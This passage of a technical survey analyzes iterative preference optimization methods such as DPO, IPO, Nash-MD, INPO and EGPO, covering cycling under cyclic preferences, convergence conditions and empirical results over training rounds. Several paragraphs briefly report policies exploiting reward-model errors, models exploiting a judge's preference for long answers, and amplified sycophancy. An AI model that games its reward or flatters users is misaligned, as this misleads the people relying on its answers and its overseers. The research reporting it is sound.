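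DPO reacts more strongly to the same preferences because, near an even split, it fits a score gap four times as large as the win-rate gap. This makes the second term under the square root 16 times as large in Chen and colleagues' formula for DPO. With m = 0.2 and η = 1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by 10 percent per round, and a full circle around it takes about 15 rounds.

### A cycle seen from inside a short pipeline

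The table shows exact IPO rounds for m = 0.2 and η = 10, starting from a policy that slightly favors A. The last column gives the policy's win rate against the response that does best against it.

| Round | A | B | C | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
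| 5 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The favorite changes from A to C to B and back to A, each time to the response that beats the previous favorite. The equal mixture of the policies from rounds zero to seven is (0.32, 0.41, 0.27). No opponent beats this mixture more than 53 percent of the time, while the round-eight policy loses to C 68 percent of the time.

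A developer who stopped after three rounds would ship a model that mostly answers C, but after five rounds the model would mostly answer B. The developer wouldn't see a repeating pattern in either case, because the pipeline ends before the policy completes a full cycle. At η = 1, five rounds turn the policy by only 33 degrees and increase its distance from the equilibrium by about 3 percent, so cycling would be invisible and nearly harmless. Real rounds often stop well short of the exact solution. If each round makes a tenth of the exact change, a nominal η of 10 behaves like 1.

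Comparing each model with its predecessor wouldn't reveal the cycling either. An exact round shifts probability toward responses that beat the current policy, so each new model wins at least half its comparisons with the last one. In the example, the round-eight model beats the round-seven model 54 percent of the time but beats the round-three model only 46 percent of the time. To detect cycling, a developer has to keep old models and compare new ones with them.

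### The outward drift does not depend on the symmetry

The drift occurs whenever preferences have an equilibrium π* that gives every response some probability. Take the logarithm of the update π_{k+1} ∝ π_k exp(ηPπ_k) and average it over π*. Every policy wins exactly half its comparisons with such an equilibrium, so

KL(π*‖π_{k+1}) = KL(π*‖π_k) + log Z_k − η/2

Here Z_k is the average of exp(η × win rate) over the current policy, whose average win rate against itself is one half. The exponential function is convex, so log Z_k is at least η/2, with equality only if every response does equally well against π_k. The divergence from the equilibrium therefore grows in every round that changes the policy. The bound on log Z_k used to prove the average-iterate guarantee limits this growth to η²/8 per round, so small steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

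Game theorists knew this before anyone applied the update to language models. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews results from 2018 showing that mirror descent and related methods can cycle, diverge or even behave chaotically in two-player zero-sum games. This is compatible with the classical theorem about their averages, which bounds how much a player would have gained in total from one fixed alternative strategy, because a player can keep that total small without ever settling.

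### Answering the last policy and solving the game

For a fixed score, each round with a moving reference is a proximal-point step and also a mirror-descent step. When the score is a win rate against the model itself, the two methods come apart. Mirror descent answers the last policy, using win rates against π_k:

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k exp(η P π_k)

A proximal-point step instead solves the whole regularized game that has π_k as its reference, so the new policy is the best reply to itself:

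π_{k+1} ∝ π_k exp(η P π_{k+1})

Near the center of the symmetric cycle, each round of answering the last policy multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + m²η²/3), and each round of solving the game divides it by the same factor. With m = 0.2 and η = 10, five rounds of answering increase a small distance about eightfold, and five rounds of solving reduce it to about an eighth. A larger step size η makes answering less stable and solving converge faster.

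The KL calculation gives a general version. Averaging the logarithm of the second update over π* and then over π_{k+1} gives two expressions that both contain η/2 − log Z. Subtracting one from the other leaves

KL(π*‖π_{k+1}) = KL(π*‖π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k)

when π* gives every response some probability. If it does not, the divergence falls by at least this much, provided that π_k gives probability to every response π* uses. Each solved game thus brings the policy closer to the equilibrium unless it is already there.

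But the update defines the new policy in terms of itself. A developer cannot label comparisons against a model that doesn't exist yet, so each practical method approximates the solution with a sequence of rounds that train the policy against known opponents.

### Anchoring until the rounds contract

The simplest way to make the rounds settle is to leave some weight on the original model. In the symmetric cycle with m = 0.2 and fully on-policy sampling, the rounds settle near the equilibrium only if η is below 3.8 at α = 0.9 and below 7.5 at α = 0.5. Even with a fixed reference, η must be below 8.7, because the opponents still change every round. For DPO, each limit is a quarter as large, so the common setting of β = 0.1, or η = 10, is far above all three.

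Chen and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences and any starting policy that gives every response some probability:

α + (ηλ/2) ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

The proof compares two runs that start from different policies and measures the gap between their log-probabilities, after subtracting each policy's average log-probability. In each round, the reference carries over a fraction α of that gap. The win rates add at most ηλ‖P − 1/2‖ times the gap between the policies' probabilities, which is at most half the log-probability gap. Here ‖P − 1/2‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of win-rate margins can lengthen a vector. If α + ηλ‖P − 1/2‖/2 < 1, all runs converge to the same fixed point.

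The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the symmetric cycle the norm is √3 m, about 0.35, so at α = 0.9 and λ = 1 the theorem requires η below 0.58, while the local limit is 3.8. The theorem's limit is lower partly because the proof has to cover policies that split their probability between two responses, which react more strongly than an even three-way split. The proof also adds the two effects as if they pointed the same way, although they are perpendicular in the cycle.

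Chen and colleagues describe the norm as a measure of how far P can cause cycling, but it can also be large for preferences with no cycle, because any margin contributes to it. Their general bound on the norm grows in proportion to the number of responses, so it would require vanishingly small steps for a language model. When each response ties with all but d others, they give α + ηλd/4 < 1 as a sufficient condition for the rounds to settle.

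We can remove the condition's dependence on the number of responses by measuring the gap between two runs differently. For each response, we subtract its log-probability in one run from its log-probability in the other, and the gap is the largest of these differences minus the smallest. Let M be the largest margin, so that every win rate lies between 1/2 − M and 1/2 + M. The same argument then shows that α + ηλM < 1 guarantees convergence.

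With fully on-policy sampling, this guarantee covers only limited changes to the original model. The fixed point is then the regularized equilibrium for the permanent penalty τ = β(1 − α), and the condition becomes τ > M, whatever the step size. The win rates of two responses differ by at most 2M, so at such an equilibrium the odds between any two responses are within a factor of e², about 7.4, of their odds under the original model. A developer who wants larger changes needs another argument for convergence.

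Drawing some opponents from a fixed source also helps the rounds settle, but it changes where they settle. In the earlier asymmetric cycle, the equilibrium is (0.50, 0.33, 0.17). If a uniform source supplies a fifth of the opponents and the reference moves fully, the fixed point shifts to (0.54, 0.33, 0.13), because the policy compensates for the source.

Chen and colleagues' convergence condition for DPO is much stricter because it divides ηλ by the square of the smallest probability with which any response can appear as an opponent. For three responses, a uniform source, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the condition requires η to be below about 0.007.

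### Nash-MD and INPO

The rounds can settle without a strong anchor if the step is small enough. Setting the reference share to α = 1 − ητ keeps τ as the permanent penalty whatever the step size η. In the symmetric cycle, the rounds settle for any positive τ as long as η is below 2τ/(τ² + m²/3). With m = 0.2 and the best choice of η, the distance from the equilibrium halves about every 2.5 rounds at τ = 0.1 but only about every 190 rounds at τ = 0.01. A weak penalty allows the rounds to settle close to the unregularized equilibrium, but it barely damps the rotation.

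Nash-MD uses this mixture of the latest and original models as the reference and also draws the opponents from it. Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π*_τ‖π_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*_τ‖π_k) + 2η²

where π*_τ is the regularized equilibrium. At a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. If the step size falls as 2/(τ(k + 2)), the divergence after K rounds is at most 8/(τ²(K + 1)), so the last iterate converges. The theorem assumes exact rounds and a separate parameter for every response. At τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of 0.1.

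The error that remains at a constant step size comes from Nash-MD itself, not from a loose proof. At a fixed point, the model is the regularized best response to a mixture of itself and the reference model, rather than to itself alone, so it differs slightly from the regularized equilibrium. As the step size shrinks to zero, the mixture approaches the latest model and the difference disappears.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same mixed reference but samples all responses from the latest model, which is easier than sampling from a mixture of two models. The method, INPO, is therefore the partly moving reference with λ = 1 and an IPO loss. It trains directly on which of two responses won, so it doesn't need to estimate each response's win rate. The paper proves the same kind of bound as for Nash-MD, with a larger constant, and the last iterate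 again converges to the regularized equilibrium at a rate of 1/K if the step size falls over time.

The theorem assumes that log(π_k/π_0) stays within some bound B for every policy the rounds produce. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) object that nobody has verified this assumption. For exact rounds with ητ at most 1, however, the assumption holds with B = 1/τ. Each round keeps a fraction 1 − ητ of the old log-ratios and adds η times a win rate between 0 and 1, so if no two log-ratios differ by more than 1/τ before a round, the same is true after it. The rounds start at π_0, where all log-ratios are zero. The objection still applies to trained networks, whose errors can push a log-ratio past the bound.

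### Refreshing the reference only after the game settles

Nash-MD and INPO stop at the regularized equilibrium because the original model stays part of the reference in every round. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes solving one regularized game, making its equilibrium the reference for the next, and repeating. The paper calls this reference the magnet. Each round within a game maximizes the win rate against the current policy, minus a penalty of weight τ on distance from the magnet and a penalty of weight 1/η on distance from the current policy.

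The magnet stays fixed within each regularized game, so the inner rounds can converge. Wang and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent to show that each inner round divides the divergence from the regularized equilibrium by at least 1 + ητ if η is at most τ/L², where L bounds how quickly the payoffs change as the policies change. Each refresh then completes one proximal-point step, which brings the policy closer to the equilibrium of the original game. The last iterate converges to that equilibrium without a permanent penalty.

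This works only if the inner rounds get close enough to a solution before each refresh. In one example, the symmetric cycle with m = 0.2, τ = 0.1 and η = 4, each game starts with both the policy and the magnet at the last refresh. Refreshing after every round is the original spiral with a different step size, and the distance from the equilibrium grows by 5 percent per refresh. It grows by 6 percent with two rounds per refresh and by 1 percent with three. It shrinks by 6 percent with four rounds and by 15 percent with five, and would shrink by 35 percent if each game were fully solved.

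Wang and colleagues' implementation departs from their theory on this point. To store only one extra model, it samples the opponents from the magnet and replaces both together. The opponent therefore stays fixed between refreshes, and each response's win rate is a fixed score. Exact training would converge to a policy proportional to π_ref exp(Pπ_ref/τ), which is a multiplicative-weights update against the last reference with step size 1/τ. Longer inner training doesn't change this, and repeated rounds spiral outward when preferences are cyclic. To follow the theory, the developer would have to compare new responses with the current policy's while keeping the magnet fixed.

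### Looking one round ahead

Extragradient methods, which go back to work by Korpelevich in 1976, approximate a solved game with two updates. The model first takes a trial step against its current self. It then returns to where it was and takes the real step, with the trial model as the opponent:

π_trial ∝ π_k^(1−ητ) π_0^(ητ) exp(η P π_k)

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^(1−ητ) π_0^(ητ) exp(η P π_trial)

The trial model approximates the opponent's next policy, so the real step is roughly a response to that policy rather than the last one. Zhou and colleagues apply this to preference games in EGPO, where each update needs two sets of comparisons.

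Optimistic methods predict the next round's win rates by adding the change since the previous round to the current win rates, so 2Pπ_k − Pπ_{k−1} replaces Pπ_k in the exponent. They need only one set of comparisons per round, but they have to store the previous round's win rates.

The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies a small distance from the equilibrium each round, in the long run, for the symmetric cycle with m = 0.2 and no permanent penalty.

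| Step size η | Answer the last policy | Solve the game | Extragradient | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.007 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 1.058 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| 10 | 1.528 | 0.655 | 1.202 | 2.252 |

Prediction works as long as the policy doesn't turn too far in one round. In this example, extragradient rounds settle if η is below 8.7, and optimistic rounds settle if η is below 5. With larger steps the prediction overshoots, and at η = 10 the optimistic method is less stable than plain answering.

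Zhou and colleagues prove that the last iterate of EGPO converges to the regularized equilibrium, with the divergence shrinking by a factor of 1 − ητ per update. The proof requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. For three responses and τ = 0.1, the guaranteed divergence halves about every 49 updates. For a million responses, halving it would take around 14 million updates, so the theorem doesn't explain how the method behaves on a language model.

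Noisy comparisons also add 4σ² log(3N)/τ to the bound, where σ² measures the noise in each response's estimated win rate. One comparison per response gives σ² = 1/4. With three responses (N = 3) and τ = 0.1, the added term is then 22, so the bound is useless. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 220 comparisons per response for each estimate.

With exact updates, EGPO can also come close to the equilibrium of the original game. If the original policy is uniform, the developer can set τ = ε/(4 log N) for a target accuracy ε. After enough updates, no opponent then beats the last iterate by more than about ε. For three responses and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed distance halves about every 210 updates. However, a language model's original policy is far from uniform. Cai and colleagues also point out that, under such guarantees, the developer must fix the penalty for a planned number of rounds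 and has no guarantee for earlier rounds.

The optimistic method needs no penalty. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier work shows that its last iterate converges in zero-sum games, and that if the equilibrium is unique, it does so at a geometric rate that depends on the game. But they also cite a proof that no single rate covers all games, so the last iterate can take arbitrarily long to converge. They contribute a reduction that turns the average iterates of one algorithm into the last iterates of another. Applying it to the optimistic method gives an error of order (log N)/K after every round K. But the new iterate is an average of policies, so it has the same drawback for language models as the average iterate.

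The following table gives the guarantee for exact rounds of each method.

| Method | Equilibrium | Does the last iterate converge? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original game | No, only the average | Step size suited to the number of rounds |
| Partly moving reference, λ = 1 | Regularized game | Yes, geometrically | α + ηM < 1, or the norm condition |
| Nash-MD | Regularized game | Yes, at rate 1/K | Step size falls over time |
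| INPO | Regularized game | Yes, at rate 1/K | Step size falls over time, bounded log-ratios |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization, in theory | Original game | Yes, in the limit | Each game nearly solved before a refresh |
| EGPO | Regularized game, or close to the original one | Yes, geometrically | Step size shrinks with the number of responses |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original game | Yes, but possibly very slowly | Small enough step size |

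### Simulations on the cyclic ratings

The evidence on realistic preferences comes mainly from the 118 cyclic matrices that Chen and colleagues built from HelpSteer ratings. They used the same set-up as for the transitive matrices, discarded the early rounds, and measured the variance of each response's probability over the remaining ones. The variance is zero if a run settles and grows with the size of the swings.

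For IPO, the average variance rose with both α and ηλ, as the instability condition predicts. Results differed widely between matrices, particularly at aggressive settings. When Chen and colleagues varied η and λ separately, small values of both kept the variance near zero for most values of α.

For DPO, η and λ mattered strongly and α hardly at all. The formula for the symmetric cycle may explain this. A one-point difference in ratings gives a margin of 0.23, and at that margin exact DPO rounds are unstable once ηλ exceeds about 1.9, even with a fixed reference. Past that point, anchoring can reduce the swings but can't stop them.

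Chen and colleagues added the same sampling noise as in their transitive runs. Strongly oscillating runs from the same underlying matrix then differed in the size, timing and length of their cycles, and averaging the runs made the oscillation look much smaller. Averaging a benchmark score over prompts at different points in their cycles would have the same effect.

The instability also occurred in simulations beyond the symmetric example. These simulations don't establish how often it would affect a real model, because the cycles came from randomly choosing a rating attribute for each pair.

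### Language-model experiments

A direct test for cycling would use prompts with known cyclic preferences, run many rounds, and compare the latest model with models from several rounds earlier on each prompt. Experiments on the proposed fixes mostly measure general quality instead.

Munos and colleagues come closest to comparing a last iterate with an average. They trained summarization models by several methods and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judge them. In one method, Nash-EMA, the opponent's weights are a moving average of past weights. The averaged model won 48 percent of its comparisons with the last iterate at one averaging rate and 66 percent at a slower rate. Cycling would produce a result like the second, but averaging weights also smooths out ordinary training noise, so either could explain it.

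They also compared different training opponents. A model trained only against the original model beat it 94 percent of the time, but won 15 percent of comparisons with an ordinary RLHF model. Nash-MD with one-eighth of its mixture weight on the original model beat pure self-play 59 percent of the time, although both beat the original model 98 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods separately and warn against ranking them from these results.

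Wang and colleagues show the last-iterate problem only in a small game, Kuhn poker, where standard deep reinforcement learning methods fail to approach the equilibrium. They ran their language models for three or four rounds. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained for safety, beat its starting point in 51.8, 69.9 and 79.5 percent of GPT-4o's judgments after successive rounds. A version that used the same number of prompts without self-play won 30.1 percent and tied 54.2 percent.

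In an ablation, keeping the reference fixed gave worse results, which Wang and colleagues attribute to convergence to the regularized equilibrium instead of the original one. But moving the reference also weakens the total penalty, which alone would produce such a gap even when optimizing a fixed score. Safety preferences are also unlikely to contain many cycles, because safety is a single criterion.

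Zhang and colleagues report that INPO raised a Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate to 42.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate to 37.8 percent on Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge. They report a relative gain of at least 27.7 percent over the best earlier online methods. Both benchmarks compare the model with a fixed opponent and average over prompts, so they can't show whether its policy is circling.

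Zhou and colleagues measured distance from equilibrium directly in small simulated games. EGPO converged at a geometric rate in these games, with its largest advantage at τ = 0.01, where damping is weakest. At larger penalties, plain mirror descent on the regularized game did about as well, and Nash-MD leveled off at a nonzero error, as its theory predicts.

Their language-model experiment is less informative about cycling. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models for ten epochs with each of six methods, using a classifier as the source of true preferences. For each method they kept only the two checkpoints that did best against the original model, which would hide any oscillation. The EGPO checkpoints beat the original model 77 percent of the time and won between 51 and 74 percent of their comparisons with the other methods' checkpoints.

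Every comparison in Zhou and colleagues' results fits a single ranking, with EGPO first, Magnetic Preference Optimization second, Nash-MD third and the original model last, so the preferences do not form a cycle. Zhou and colleagues see non-transitive preferences in these results because Magnetic Preference Optimization did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the original model but beat Nash-MD head to head. The margins violate strong transitivity by about one or two percentage points.

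## When a further round helps and when it makes the model worse

Cyclic preferences can make a further round harmful, but real runs often stall or decline after two or three rounds on tasks that show little sign of cycles. For a fixed score, the exact theory predicts no decline, because each exact round with a moving reference raises the average score by β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the old and new models. Developers can rarely count on all six premises behind this result: the score stays the same, training solves each round exactly, the sampled responses cover the ones that matter, the network can represent the solution, preferences contain no cycle, and the evaluation measures the score that training raises.

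### What breaks when a premise fails

If the score changes between rounds, an exactly solved round still raises the policy's average on that round's score, but the gains do not necessarily accumulate. A retrained reward model may give low scores in round four to responses it scored highly in round three. A policy that exploits a reward model's errors can also produce worse responses while its learned score rises. If preferences are cyclic, each model can beat its predecessor and still lose to an older one.

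A network's limits matter less than one might expect. The network can represent the previous model π_k, since it has just produced it, and π_k pays no penalty in the next round. The best policy the network can represent must do at least as well on that round's objective, so

E_{k+1}[r] ≥ E_k[r] + β KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k)

where both sides are averages over the training prompts. This average cannot fall, even if the exact solution is out of reach. But one set of weights serves every prompt, so the score can fall on an individual prompt, or on a kind of prompt that the training data leaves out.

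The iterative DPO run that He and colleagues reported in 2024 is a likely example. Its training prompts were not designed for mathematics or code. The model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose in all three rounds, but its average on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, fell from 7.64 to 7.63, 7.52 and 7.43. In the five categories closest to the training data, the average rose from 9.14 to 9.31, then fell to 9.17 and 9.14. Whether the second and third rounds helped therefore depends on the benchmark.

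### How much error a round can absorb

Suppose training ends at π_new and the exact solution is π_exact. The one-round identity gives the shortfall in the regularized objective, ε = β KL(π_new‖π_exact). The old model's shortfall on the same objective is β KL(π_k‖π_exact). Subtracting one from the other and adding back the penalty that π_new pays gives

E_new[r] − E_k[r] = β KL(π_k‖π_exact) + β KL(π_new‖π_k) − ε

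The second term on the right is never negative, so the average score rises whenever ε is below β KL(π_k‖π_exact), meaning that the new model is closer to the exact solution than the old model was. A round that moves toward the exact solution and stops halfway always meets this condition.

The table gives the tolerated error for the running example, where β = 1 and A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 2 and starting probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

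| Model before the round | π_0 | π_1 | π_2 | π_3 | π_4 | π_5 | π_10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated error ε | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.00015 |

If every round had an error of 0.1, the guarantee would fail in the first round, hold for the next three and fail again from the fifth. In this example, the tolerance late in training is about 37 percent of the score still to be gained, so a constant error eventually exceeds it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a round with a larger error may still help.

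Some errors shrink along with the tolerance. A mistake in the learned scores can only shift probability among responses the model still gives, so it does less harm as the model concentrates on C. A mistake in the scores of two responses does lasting harm only if it reverses their order. Errors in carrying out each round's optimization need not shrink. If each round wrongly puts 1 percent of the probability on A, the average score settles just below 1.98, however many rounds follow. DPO's tendency to push probability toward responses outside the training data could cause such an error.

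### Sampling error grows with the number of rounds

He and colleagues' bound for iterative DPO sets this kind of error against the benefit of more rounds. Let N be the number of comparisons per round, |Π| the number of policies the model can represent, and δ the probability that the bound fails. Up to constants and logarithms, the shortfall in average score after K rounds is at most

β/K + √( K Σ_k κ_k log(K|Π|/δ) / (N β²) )

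The first term is the optimization error, which would remain with unlimited data. The second is the sampling error, and it contains a coverage ratio κ_k for each round:

κ_k = max_y π_K(y) π_K*(y) / π_k(y)²

Here π_K* is the exact counterpart of the trained model π_K. The ratio is large if the final model often gives a response that round k's sampler almost never produced. Round k's data then contains little information about that response, and with a moving reference, the resulting error stays in the sum of scores.

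If the trained and exact models agree in the running example, κ_0 is 37 after one round. After five rounds the ratios add up to about 9,100, and the first round's sampler accounts for 97 percent of that. With the extra factor K, keeping the sampling term at its first-round size would take about 1,200 times as many comparisons per round.

He et al. summarize the sampling error as growing like √K, but this treats the sum of the coverage ratios as constant. When the trained model is close to its exact counterpart, each ratio is at least about 1, so the sum and the whole sampling error term grow at least in proportion to K. If the ratios stayed constant, the bound would depend on K and β only through the total step K/β, and would fall and then rise as that step grew. Collecting 16 times as many comparisons per round would double the total step that minimizes the bound.

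A rising bound doesn't prove that the model is getting worse, and for language models the bound is far too loose to predict the best number of rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier training run in which the average ratio π/π_0 exceeded e^25, which would put κ_0 above e^50. The paper also reports an average KL divergence of 456 between Google's 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. Comparisons between one model's responses can therefore be nearly useless for finding the best policy of another, which is the paper's argument for sampling from the latest model every round.

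Sampling from the latest model does not guarantee coverage either. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a worst case in which INPO, the self-play method with a partly moving reference, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially in 1/τ, where τ is the permanent penalty. At τ = 0.01, with fewer than about 1.8 billion samples, INPO remains a fixed distance from the equilibrium with 90 percent probability. In the same paper, INPO substantially improved a Llama model with 20,000 prompts per round and an even smaller τ, so good responses were evidently not as rare there as in the constructed case.

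### What the momentum step trades

With the momentum that He and colleagues add to speed up the rounds, the reference moves past the newly trained model in the direction of the latest change:

π_ref ∝ π_new (π_new/π_old)^γ

where π_new and π_old are the models that the last two rounds produced. He and colleagues write α for γ and set it to 0.3. They apply the step to the network's weights, so it requires no extra training or data.

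With a fixed score, three rounds with momentum γ = 0.3 have the same total step as 1 + 1.3 + 1.39 = 3.69 ordinary rounds. In the long run, each round counts as 1/(1 − γ), or about 1.43, ordinary rounds. Momentum replaces β with β(1 − γ) in both terms of the bound, which multiplies the optimization error by 1 − γ and the sampling error by 1/(1 − γ). This is the same trade as lowering the penalty. If the score changes between rounds, momentum also gives older scores more weight. In this example, the weights from the first round to the third are 1.39, 1.3 and 1, so errors from the first round, which has the worst coverage, count the most.

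For the experiment, He and colleagues split about 60,000 prompts into three parts, used one part per round, and trained on the responses that PairRM ranked best and worst for each prompt. With momentum, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 29.6 percent after the second round and 31.7 percent after the third, 2.6 and 1.8 points higher than without it. The answers after the third round were also about 200 characters longer.

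Momentum's final advantage is small compared with how much the win rate varied with γ. Across six values of γ between 0.1 and 0.6, the win rate after the first momentum step ranged from 24.4 to 28.2 percent with no clear pattern. The chosen value, 0.3, was the best of the six, so part of the advantage may come from selecting γ on the benchmark itself. Since momentum acts like a weaker KL penalty, plain iterative DPO with β about a fifth lower would be a fairer baseline.

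### Two or three good rounds

The same pattern appears in tasks with a more objective score. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to rewrite proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Separate models were trained to make proofs shorter, to divide them into more independent parts, and to cite fewer outside results. A program computes each measure, so no reward model or human judge can introduce a bias. In every round, the model wrote new candidates and was trained on comparisons between better and worse proofs, including data from the previous round.

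*BideDPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies repeated DPO to image generation. The model has to follow a text prompt and a second input, such as a depth map, which gives the distance of each point in the scene. In each round, the latest model generates 5,000 samples for new comparisons.

The table lists these results with those for iterative DPO on text, including the run in which *TPMM-DPO* reversed 10 percent of the verdicts. Higher is better in every row. Each ImProver 2 figure is the average improvement over the original proof, counting only the best of 16 attempts.

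| Study and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 17.1 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 30.0 | – |
| *TPMM-DPO*, score from the labeling model | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.621 | 0.589 | – |
| Ahuja and colleagues, shorter proofs | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, more modular proofs | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
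| Ahuja and colleagues, fewer citations | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, images matching the text (%) | 49 | 84 | 85 | 88 | 86 |

Ahuja and colleagues attribute the late declines to saturation. They think the model first learns the most common and productive rewrites, and later rounds concentrate on narrower or noisier examples. Saturation explains why gains stop, but a decline needs a further cause, because an exact round cannot lower the average score. In the run that reduced citations, the share of problems with a proof that Lean accepted fell from 75 percent before training to 46 percent after round two and 37 percent after round three, which suggests that the model was attempting riskier edits.

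The design also makes a final decline likely. Ahuja and colleagues trained each model until its improvement on a validation set fell, then kept the best checkpoint. Even a model that had only stopped improving would end with a decline once noise lowered its score in one round.

The decline in the image experiment is too small to interpret. The benchmark has 100 cases, so the drop from 88 to 86 percent is two images. The standard error of each figure is more than 3 points. The model's error in following the depth map also rose in round four, to slightly above its level after round one, which is weak evidence that the decline is real.

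Few of these studies repeat the training with different random seeds. Nan and colleagues ran each method three times, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and training for three rounds. INPO's average win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 52.4 percent after round two to 50.8 percent after round three, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.9 points, so the decline could be noise. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* gives a stronger warning about single runs, though its evidence comes from repeated supervised fine-tuning. One run had amplified the "lucky" trait, but none of ten repeats with new seeds and the same starting model and settings did. Another had amplified sycophancy, which happened again in five of ten such repeats.

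Step size had a much clearer effect. Nan and colleagues increased INPO's step size η to 2, 4 and 8 times its default, and at the two largest settings they also lowered the permanent penalty. After three rounds, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, with GPT-4o mini as judge, was 53.7 percent at the default and 52.1, 46.3 and 30.2 percent at the larger steps. The untrained model scored 34.8 percent, which was better than the model trained with the largest step.

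DENPO, the paper's own method, adds a term that keeps the new model close to the last one and a second model that explores responses about which the comparisons so far give little information. Its win rate rose from 52.0 to 58.3 percent over the same range of step sizes, with a standard deviation of about 1 point at the largest step size. The best step size therefore depends on how well a method controls its errors, as the tolerance condition suggests. DENPO takes about twice as much computing time per round as INPO.

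### Runs of more than five rounds

Nan and colleagues also continued one INPO run to round six, to roughly match the computing time of three rounds of DENPO. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 54.0 percent at its best earlier checkpoint to 45.6 percent, and its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 51.8 to 33.8 percent, below the untrained model's 36.4. This is a single run, but the declines are several times the variation between seeds at round three. The default settings give a reference share of two-thirds, so with exact rounds and a fixed score, the model would cover 91 percent of the distance to its limit in six rounds and then settle. It got much worse instead, so the anchor did not prevent whatever errors training introduced from degrading the model.

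Performance does not necessarily decline over six rounds. It only leveled off in the self-play run by Li, Zhang and colleagues, though that run's fixed set of answers also limits how far a model can drift.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest sequence, 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The eight versions released after the public launch were each tested on randomly chosen users for seven days, and seven of them increased engagement. The aim was to make people use the characters more, so the tests do not show whether the answers were better in other respects.

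The exception was version 12, which left the breadth of engagement almost unchanged and lowered its depth by 2.9 percent. Before release, the reward model had scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time on prompts from user traffic, higher than the usual 50 to 65 percent, but only 43.7 percent of the time on prompts from internal testing. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60 percent and treat 65 percent as the limit, which in effect caps the step size. The next three versions improved engagement again.

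Each of the 15 versions starts again from Llama 3.1 rather than from the previous version's weights. Each then goes through supervised training, DPO, and online reinforcement learning, whose reference is a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints. Progress passes between versions through new user conversations and comparisons, so an old reward model's errors don't stay in the reference, although they can persist in the data. The repeated gains are evidence for restarting with fresh data, but they are only weak evidence about starting each round from the previous round's weights.

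### Length and variety over the rounds

Longer answers are the most consistent side effect. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO raised the average answer length to about 5,600, nearly three times GPT-4's. The raw win rate rose quickly, but the length-controlled win rate was only 12 percent after the third round. Adding a length penalty to the training objective prevented most of the growth. *AIPO* (2024) finds that growing length severely hurts iterative training, and changes the training objective to limit the growth.

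This growth can also hide what the model is learning. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) examines a single round of DPO, in which the win rate peaked within a few hundred steps while length and KL divergence kept increasing. With a length penalty, the win rate improved steadily and ended higher, with less than 40 percent of the divergence and about half the length. According to the paper, the model trained without the penalty quickly exploited GPT-4's preference for long answers and then failed to learn subtler features of the data.

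Further rounds usually reduce the variety of a model's solutions, but the effect of that loss depends on the method. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) trains models repeatedly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and tests them on harder algebra problems. Repeated supervised fine-tuning, alone or combined with DPO, worsened results on the harder problems, whereas iterative DPO improved them. The gap between easy and difficult problems widened under all three methods. The paper suggests that falling diversity of solutions may be the bottleneck, so a model can gain accuracy on average while losing some of the alternative approaches that hard problems need.

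### Why a run stops improving

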